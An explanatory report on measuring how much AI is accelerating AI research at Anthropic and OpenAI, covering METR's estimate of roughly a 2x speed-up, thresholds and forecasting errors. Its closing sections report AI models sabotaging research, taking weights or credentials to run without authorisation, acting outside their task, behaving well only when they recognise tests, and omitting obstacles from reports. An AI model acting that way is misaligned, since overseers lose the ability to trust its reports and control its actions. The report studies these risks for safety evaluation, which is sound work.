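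New chips and data centres may also take years to add, whereas a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Better AI can help pay for the chips and data centres by bringing in revenue and investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop alongside the effects of progress in one field of research on others, and finds that the two kinds of feedback can strengthen each other and offset diminishing returns. A company with r slightly below 1 might therefore still accelerate as it bought more chips, though more slowly than in a speed-up driven by software alone.

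Chan and colleagues argue that a huge AI workforce could make a big difference, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. They are right about the slowdown, but it is weak evidence of how much a larger or faster workforce would speed up progress. Suppose a project takes one week of thinking and one week of experiments. If the researchers thought ten times more slowly, the project would take 11 weeks instead of two, or 5.5 times as long, but if they thought ten times faster, it would still take 1.1 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast.

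### How much each new model helps

The formula with S^(λ − β) applies once AI does all the research. Companies still use people and AI together, so the strength of the feedback depends on how much more research they get done with each new model.

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point of "self-sustaining acceleration", where better AI would be enough to speed up progress even if the company added no staff or chips. In simplified form, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

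- r, the return to research, which they put at 1.
- The proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- The number of points gained from a given proportional improvement in software, which they put at 6.5. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of software nearly double research effort, and a full doubling is just enough to keep the pace steady at r = 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from the older model to the newer one had raised its research productivity by 15%.

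To estimate the actual figure, the paper starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about 4x, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points works out to 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold.

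On these figures, the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration. The authors consider 4x very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to tasks people do, whereas research as a whole also depends on chips. Both points suggest the true figure was below 9%.

But 9% is an average, and the latest models may have added much more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would have been about 19% per point. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 1.9, the top of the range in the 22-author paper, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, which is already below the 9% estimate. If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 19%.

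In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They thought its most uncertain part was how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models became more capable. They gave several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper when they say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

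### A spurt or a runaway

Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one ten times cheaper without improving the other. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was, so training is 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved step became free, training would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speed-up like this a growth spurt. Some parts of the process also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

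The spurts are most likely where a computer can easily check whether a change has worked. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers had said that AI was contributing to research but picking only the low-hanging fruit. The robot can greatly speed up the harvest for a while, but unless it learns to reach higher, people still have to pick the rest.

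Data could be another limit. The 22-author paper reports that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check may make up for this in programming and mathematics, but in biology progress may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

### Estimates of how fast a takeoff would be

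An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but how quickly depends as much on the starting pace as on r. In the example where r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. If software were improving tenfold a year at the start, the highest estimate in the table above, the first doubling would take 3.6 months and the same rise would take about two years.

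Chan and colleagues get a faster result. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation is a useful guide to what the feedback could do, but it leaves out the limits on chips, data and training time that they consider possible.

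Davidson and Houlden, who gave the earlier 60% estimate for more than three years of progress in one year, simulated the period after full automation with the supply of chips held constant. They think AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times its recent pace and might be more than ten times, but would not reach 30 times without a major new paradigm. Because they compare software progress alone with past progress from software and chips together, three years of AI progress in one year means six years of software progress.

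Many of Davidson and Houlden's inputs are guesses. One reader pointed out on LessWrong that half the inputs for one central estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies. The reader also found no argument for the assumption that software could improve by the equivalent of four to ten years of recent progress beyond the efficiency of human brains. This limit determines how far the process can go before improvements run out. Davidson and Houlden write that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

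Other forecasters considered a smaller acceleration unlikely in the near term. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. These figures are lower partly because they include the chance that AI does not automate research by then, whereas Davidson and Houlden's estimate assumes it does. They also predate the models released in 2026.

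The time each round of improvement takes also limits a speed-up. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If each round takes at least three months, for example because the company must train a new model from scratch, at most four models can arrive in a year, though progress can still accelerate if each brings a larger improvement than the last. The largest training runs now take three months or more. A company could shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model instead, but nobody knows how far that can go.

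A minimum of three months per round would not make a takeoff safe. If each round brought a year's worth of progress, four rounds would bring four years of progress in a single year. That exceeds the threefold speed-up Forethought proposed as a danger level, even without a mathematical explosion.

### What a doubling reveals

Suppose careful measurements show that AI has doubled a company's pace of progress without any unusual increase in staff or chips. The tasks and waiting times that AI did not shorten must then have taken up no more than half of the old schedule, or the pace could not have doubled. If experiments set a hard limit on the company's progress, that limit must be at least twice the old pace. The measurement would be the same whether the limit was just above 2x or at 30x.

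The doubling is not enough to determine λ either. AI has doubled the company's research effort if λ is 1, and quadrupled it if λ is 0.5. Telling these cases apart would require measuring how much the effort rose, which can't be done by counting AI-written code.

β becomes visible only as software improves and ideas get harder. To keep the pace at 2x, a company with an r of 1.5 must increase its effort about 1.6-fold each time its software doubles. A company with an r of 0.67 must increase it about 2.8-fold. After three doublings, the first company needs four times its earlier effort and the second needs nearly 23 times. A company that stayed at 2x throughout and kept good records of its effort could therefore estimate its own r. But the first of those doublings would tell it little, because a small error in the measured effort could change the answer.

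Before full automation, the company also needs to know how much each new model adds to its research output. It could give some researchers the new model while others kept the old one, and compare how much they got done. If one more point on the capabilities index brought 5% more research, the feedback would probably be too weak to sustain an acceleration. If it brought 20%, the company would be above the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which assumes that r is about 1.

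The limit set by chips is harder to find because a company's staff and chips usually grow at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with twice as much of both. If they expected 10% more from doubling the researchers but 50% more from doubling both, the company would already be short of chips, and a larger AI workforce would not take it far beyond 2x. If they instead expected 45% more from doubling the researchers alone, chips would not yet be holding the company back much.

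## Whether the speed-up can be measured in time

Developers have four main ways to measure how much AI has sped up their research. They can test models on research tasks, ask staff how much AI helps, record the work staff delegate to it, and plot how fast scores on a capabilities index are rising. Estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 ranged from about 2x to 12x.

### Test tasks

A developer can test a model as soon as it finishes training, before anyone has used it for real research, so test tasks can give the earliest warning. But the tests become less useful as models approach perfect scores. If one model completes 95% of the tasks and its successor completes 98%, the successor could be slightly better or vastly better, and the developer would need harder tasks to find out. Anthropic had this problem by August 2026, when it wrote in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly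 faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate".

METR has had the same trouble with publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

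Two tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. In its August report, Anthropic described Model 2, a system it planned to use only inside the company. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index, or about a month of progress. Yet it scored far above Claude Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 many general skills because it wanted the model for research. If so, a company could make its models much better at AI research with little change in their index scores.

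### What researchers say about themselves

Surveys are cheap enough for a company to repeat every month, but people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 study, METR found that people overestimated the effect of AI on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. Someone who reported saving 20% of their time might have been taking 20% longer. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

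Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

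A number such as 4x can also mean different things to the people who give it. A researcher who answers "4x" may well be thinking of how much faster AI made an afternoon of coding. Under the literal meaning given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for having its technical employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

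In informal Slack polls by October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

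OpenAI's September survey suggests how much the answer depends on the question asked. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. A team of ten that would make this trade thinks six people with agents get as much done as ten without, a productivity gain of about 1.7x. A team that was 12 times as productive should be willing to lose more than nine of its ten members. The companies and models differ, but probably not enough to explain a sevenfold gap. More likely, people think harder about the work AI doesn't do when they have to say what they would give up to keep it.

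The Slack polls may still be useful for showing a trend. If the same people answer the same question just as carelessly each time, a doubling of their estimates in a few months suggests that something has improved, even if both estimates are far too high.

### Code and delegated work

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by looking at what its staff and models have produced. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in the company's code output per person "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

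Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much the eightfold rise increases researchers' overall output, since they do much besides coding. Under standard economic assumptions, and if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, he finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

A simplified case shows how much code quality matters. Suppose coding and everything else matter equally to research, so that research output rises with the square root of the amount of code if the rest stays the same. Eight times as much code then produces about 2.8 times as much research. If half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold and research output has doubled. These increases in research output don't measure how much the whole company has sped up.

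Records of the work delegated to AI measure something closer to what the automation thresholds describe. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share of work Claude "led" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the reported shares could be too high or too low.

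Benjamin Todd extended that line and, in a post that thezvi quotes, got a date of mid-2027 for Claude leading Anthropic's internal research and the end of 2027 for something near full automation. Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the tasks that people still keep for themselves are probably the hardest to hand over. The share of work Claude leads also translates poorly into speed. If that 26% had once taken up 26% of research time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks on which Claude assists people, and the share it leads doesn't measure how much time that saves.

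OpenAI instead records how often its models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. Its September figures showed a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% success, which Naam contrasted with much longer horizons on benchmarks. Longer tasks often succeeded too, but Help Net Security reported that month that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

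Naam returned to the subject in November with newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success had grown much more slowly from June to October than forecasters would predict from METR's benchmarks. Google's data on its internal work also pointed to far shorter tasks than the benchmarks did. He thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

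Real work is the better guide to what a model can do alone, and anyone forecasting full automation ought to take Naam's figures seriously. OpenAI could make the figures better at measuring how fast models improve by setting aside a sample of past tasks and giving every new model the same ones. Otherwise, staff may give better models harder work.

### How long a doubling takes to show

The slope of a capabilities index measures progress directly, so there's no need to infer faster progress from evidence that AI helps. But it's a lagging indicator, because a company has to train better models before their scores can rise, and then needs enough scores to distinguish a new trend from noise. Epoch AI looks for acceleration by fitting several curves to past scores, such as a straight line and a curve that bends upwards, and checking which best predicts scores left out of the fit.

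Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. Suppose also that each model's score has a standard error of two points, meaning that about a third of scores miss the true value by more than that. Growth is the difference between two scores, so its standard error combines both of theirs and comes to about 2.8 points. By the usual 95% standard, growth has to differ from the old trend by more than about 5.5 points before the company can distinguish the change from noise.

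| Months at the new pace | Gain at the old pace | Actual gain | Gap | Speed-ups that fit the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0x to 4.2x |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.9x to 3.1x |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.4x to 2.6x |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 1.6x to 2.4x |

After two months, the scores are consistent with anything from no progress at all to a fourfold speed-up. The doubling becomes detectable after about four and a half months, by which time the company has made as much progress as it would have made in nearly nine months at the old pace. Even after a year, the company can't distinguish a 1.7x speed-up from a 2.3x one.

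Bigger speed-ups can be detected sooner. At 5x, the gap would pass 5.5 points in just over a month. But a company that finishes a new model only every three months would have nothing to score until the third month, after 15 months' worth of progress at the original pace.

The example understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that the company knows exactly what its old trend was and when it ended. Analysts usually have to estimate both from the same few models. However, a company can score more than two models, and each extra one reduces the error if the models are comparable. A small model's score is weak evidence of whether the largest models are improving faster.

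### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had the chance to use all these methods together. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff survey results. They also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

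METR took no money from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR is funded by donations and that members of its team disagreed about some of the findings.

The main result came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

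Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1x, which would hardly be an acceleration, to 2.9x when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

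dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways, including one with no trend lines at all. A single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change in the trend, fits the scores badly. A jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits them quite well. A company that ignored the jump would overestimate its current pace, and one that blamed everything on the jump would miss a real acceleration.

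Much of the evidence for a steeper trend comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up were lower than METR's. It estimated 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, and about 1.7x in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

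The estimates rose as scores came in, as one would expect if the pace had increased. But the new scores may not all be independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. In each pair, the scores differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, the two models add less evidence than two separately trained models would.

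Whether a speed-up appears also depends on the index, and Epoch AI's scores had shown no recent speed-up as of August. Todd could not get a clear explanation for such differences. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks that a model works through in many steps by itself, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. He would pay more attention to Anthropic's index because coding skills are more likely to start a feedback loop. That is a fair reason to use it for an AI research threshold, but its emphasis on such tasks also means that a doubling on the index is not necessarily a doubling in AI capabilities as a whole.

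### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply been increasing its training compute at a faster rate, which rules out one alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but this is weak support, because answers of 12x from individuals would also be consistent with a company-wide speed-up of 1.5x or 3x.

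In the study, METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, whether for training or for experiments, would hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. If this is correct, it answers one of the main doubts about a feedback loop, that a shortage of chips for experiments would soon stop it. But METR had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its latest view. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

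Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7x caused by AI. (Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) The number surprised them, although they forecast AI progress professionally at the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026 below 4%. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x this year.

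The forecasters shortened their timelines considerably, and METR's report was the biggest of several reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the report, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

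Someone who trusted the earlier forecasts more could interpret the result differently. When a noisy measurement is far above what well-informed people expected, measurement error usually explains part of the gap. METR's uncertainty easily allows a true AI-caused speed-up of 1.4x, which would still be above Greenblatt's range. A second measurement also matters. Lifland and colleagues' model gave a median date of February 2027 when it had to match a 1.7x speed-up in November, and a later date when it also had to match a 1.2x speed-up in May.

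### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and its estimates have been close to that since the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August Risk Report. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

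No method described here can distinguish 1.97x from 2.03x, so a company whose estimate is just under the 2x threshold may already be over it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If research was moving at double speed, those weeks would have brought more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

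Anthropic's policy does not settle how confident a company has to be that it has reached the 2x threshold. If a central estimate of 2x is enough, the company will sometimes raise the alarm when the true speed-up is 1.6x. If the whole confidence interval has to be above 2x, the company will raise the alarm late. METR's interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x around an estimate of 1.9x, and an interval with the same proportions would clear 2x only once the central estimate reached about 2.5x.

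Ajeya Cotra's reading, that METR's report shows the threshold has already been crossed, is plausible but not the only one possible. Suppose progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then have progressed at 1.2 times its earlier pace. The current policy sets the threshold at double the pace expected without significant AI help, or 2.4 times the earlier pace. On METR's central figures, Anthropic would not have reached the threshold, though 2.4 times is well within METR's range.

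Cotra could reasonably reply that the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen. If AI's contribution has been growing and nothing is about to hold it back, a speed-up of 1.7x may soon become 2x. The policy also requires that greater acceleration seem likely, while METR wrote only of a "significant risk" of it. So the disagreement concerns the next few months as much as the past year.

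Anthropic's leaders make the official decision. In the statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

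His second reason is serious because copying the methods could make the danger worse. But outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages before the redactions. thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full report without giving it to rivals.

Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what Scripps News said could be the largest such sale ever. A finding that its AI was speeding up its own development might have attracted investors or alarmed regulators, so it's hard to say which result the company had an incentive to prefer.

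### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had an easier question to answer on 17 November, because its High level depends on how much a model helps researchers, not on the pace of progress. Answering it does not require an estimate of what progress would have been without AI. OpenAI relied on the five tests described earlier and its own experience of using its models.

The most direct evidence is the poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer. Even with only 28 respondents, the true share among OpenAI's researchers would very probably be above 80% if they had been a random sample. The larger doubts are whether the respondents were typical and whether they would make the same choice if they really had to give up an engineer.

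Nearly unanimous answers also suggest that the finding came late. When a model is just as useful as an engineer, researchers would probably split about evenly over which they prefer. If 27 of 28 prefer the model, it probably passed that point a while ago, or an earlier model had already reached it.

The September survey supports the same conclusion. Researchers who would give up four in ten colleagues to keep their agents value the agents at about two-thirds of a colleague for each person who remains. An average member of an OpenAI research team may well be worth more than a mid-career engineer, so this was already close to one mid-career engineer per person. But a poll about one model can't be used to assess another, so OpenAI had to rely more heavily on tests and judgement when it placed GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

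OpenAI's fivefold threshold for its Critical level depends on how fast its models are improving, which neither the tests nor the poll measures. A measure OpenAI published in late November could help. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the company released a record of how its models' perplexity after pre-training had improved over time, proposed it as a way to measure the pace of progress, and asked other developers to release theirs.

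Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity has three advantages over a benchmark. Developers can calculate it with little computation for every model they train, no model can get a perfect score on it, and they can publish the trend without revealing the methods behind it. To compare models fairly, they would have to use the same text, divide it into fragments in the same way and keep it out of the training data.

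AI research could speed up even if perplexity kept falling at a steady rate. A company could double its progress in the later stages of training, in which models practise on problems and learn to work through long tasks, with no change in its pre-training trend.

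## Whether hazards can still be foreseen when a threshold is reached

A company could measure exactly how much AI speeds up its research and still not know what hazards to prepare for. To prepare, it needs to forecast roughly what AI will be able to do and when, identify how those abilities could cause harm, and check whether a particular model would cause that harm.

Suppose a company expects to have a model by next spring that can do a week of programming on its own. An employee points out that such a model could hide a flaw in the software used to test its successors. When the model arrives, the company has to find out whether it does this. The forecast might be wrong by six months even though the employee identified the right hazard. Or the forecast might be accurate, but nobody thinks of the flaw. The company might also get both right and then find that the model behaves well whenever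 it recognises a test, in which case the company would learn little from the tests about the rest of the model's work.

### Levels built from known paths to harm

In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Google considers the risk from a model that reaches none of these levels acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities those paths require.

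This reasoning becomes circular if anyone uses it to show that a model is safe in general. The levels come from the list of paths, so staying below them means only that the model does not pose the dangers on the list. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in four ways and the planners have thought of three. A model capable of only the fourth would pass every test based on those three, however many were run, and its results would be the same as if the fourth way did not exist.

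Google does not claim that its list is complete. It says it keeps looking for other kinds of severe risk, and it labels its levels for manipulation and loss of human control "exploratory". But evidence of a gap usually has to come from an incident or a critic, not from the tests. For example, METR pointed out in May 2026 that Anthropic's risk argument had missed a large speed-up before full automation. Critics who find one gap still can't show that there are no others.

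### A trigger that needs no list of harms

Anthropic's 2x threshold, like any trigger based on the pace of AI progress, would still apply if the worst hazard of the next models were something nobody had imagined. Google's acceleration level also depends on pace, although it belongs to a framework built from paths to harm.

The basic reason for watching the pace is that it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic put it in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce.

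A pace trigger is more useful for deciding when to act than for deciding what to do. A company that knows only that the pace of progress has doubled can slow down, tighten its security and limit what its AI agents can access. These steps help against many hazards, including some that nobody has identified. But the company can't build a specific protection, such as a filter for dangerous biological advice, until someone has identified the danger.

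In an August 2025 survey, METR (2025) asked forecasters to consider what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast. METR was so unsure where this might lead that it asked about broad signs of rapid growth or instability, such as an unprecedented rise or fall in the world's energy use or a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. These are sensible questions for a survey, but they would not help an engineer decide what protections to build.

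Measuring the pace also requires a list, but of abilities rather than harms. A capabilities index combines scores on a chosen set of tasks, so it may miss a large improvement at something else. In its report on Anthropic, which appears in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledged that it might be underestimating the acceleration because Anthropic's index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. But a list of abilities is easier to get right than a list of harms, because an index that leaves out a dangerous ability can still give a warning if that ability usually improves along with the ones it includes.

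### The forecasts for 2026

Many people who study AI progress for a living expected much less acceleration in 2026 than METR found. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In the German version on uncutnews.ch, METR says a clear acceleration would be surprising because research brings diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of at most 1.3x was also well below METR's estimate. He describes two of his errors in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had thought AI progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but came to expect it to be a good deal faster. He had also expected models' time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. The ratio turned out to be about 20, and he thought more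 than 100 was plausible. At a ratio of 20, a model with a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 40 hours on the easily checked tasks, rather than about 8.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

Errors of this size affect how much time a company has to prepare. Suppose planners expect progress at 1.2x and think a dangerous ability is a year away. If the real pace is 1.9x, the ability arrives in about seven and a half months. If the pace is 1.3x, which METR would not have found surprising, the ability arrives only about a month early.

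Not every forecast was too low. Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real research, so a planner who used benchmarks to predict when AI would work unsupervised could have prepared too early. Preparing too early is usually better than preparing too late, but it can damage the planner's credibility.

Anthropic was less surprised than outside forecasters, who could not see the scores of its unreleased models. McCandlish said the company had arranged METR's study earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". It gave METR data that included forecasts of a future model's scores. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own 2x threshold. So the company could anticipate the threshold, though perhaps only a short time ahead.

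thezvi, who had taken the companies' earlier warnings seriously, was not surprised by the doubling and thought that anyone who now had to make a big revision had been making a mistake. This suggests that outsiders could have seen it coming, although one correct expectation does not prove much about a forecasting method.

The next year may be harder to forecast. At a steady 2x speedup, Anthropic would make as much further progress by late 2027 as it used to make in two years. If the acceleration compounds instead, Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within the same year. A company would need very different protections in these two cases, and it may not learn which one it is in until well into the year.

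### The hazards OpenAI named

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it published a threat model for AI self-improvement, which describes how harm might come about. thezvi quotes parts of it. In one pathway, a model corrupts research that people rely on for later decisions. It might change the results of a test, generate unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. This could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. But if it got past automated checks and human reviewers, it could weaken the safety measures for future models.

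In another pathway, research agents obtain passwords, other credentials or a copy of a model's weights. thezvi describes the danger as a model running without authorisation.

Clymer and colleagues had warned of much the same hazards in 2025. This is some evidence that people can still name the hazards of automated AI research more than a year ahead, but it is not strong, because OpenAI's staff work in the same field as Clymer and colleagues and may overlook the same hazards.

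The pathways will matter more as people supervise less of the research. The Indian Express reported that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" at Anthropic. A researcher who receives only a finished report has much less chance of noticing a changed result than one who works through the experiment with an AI assistant.

Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents held back from manipulating people but not from other actions outside their task. This suggests that planners had missed how unevenly good behaviour can carry over to new situations.

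OpenAI's planning was also running out of risk levels for hacking, where GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both meet Critical, its highest threshold. thezvi suggests perhaps adding a fifth level to test for. Without one, OpenAI can report that its next model is better at hacking but has no agreed description of what would make it dangerous in a new way. In biology, where both models are at High, OpenAI was still developing four scenarios to help it prepare for Critical.

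### Checking a model that recognises tests

Developers usually check a model's behaviour by putting it in test situations where it could misbehave and by monitoring the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both methods were getting less reliable in 2026.

In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what models can do. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi already considered highly aware of being tested.

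A clean result can be much weaker evidence than it looks if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If the tests resemble its real work, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 100 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The company can't make this correction because it doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

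The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the models harder to keep safe.

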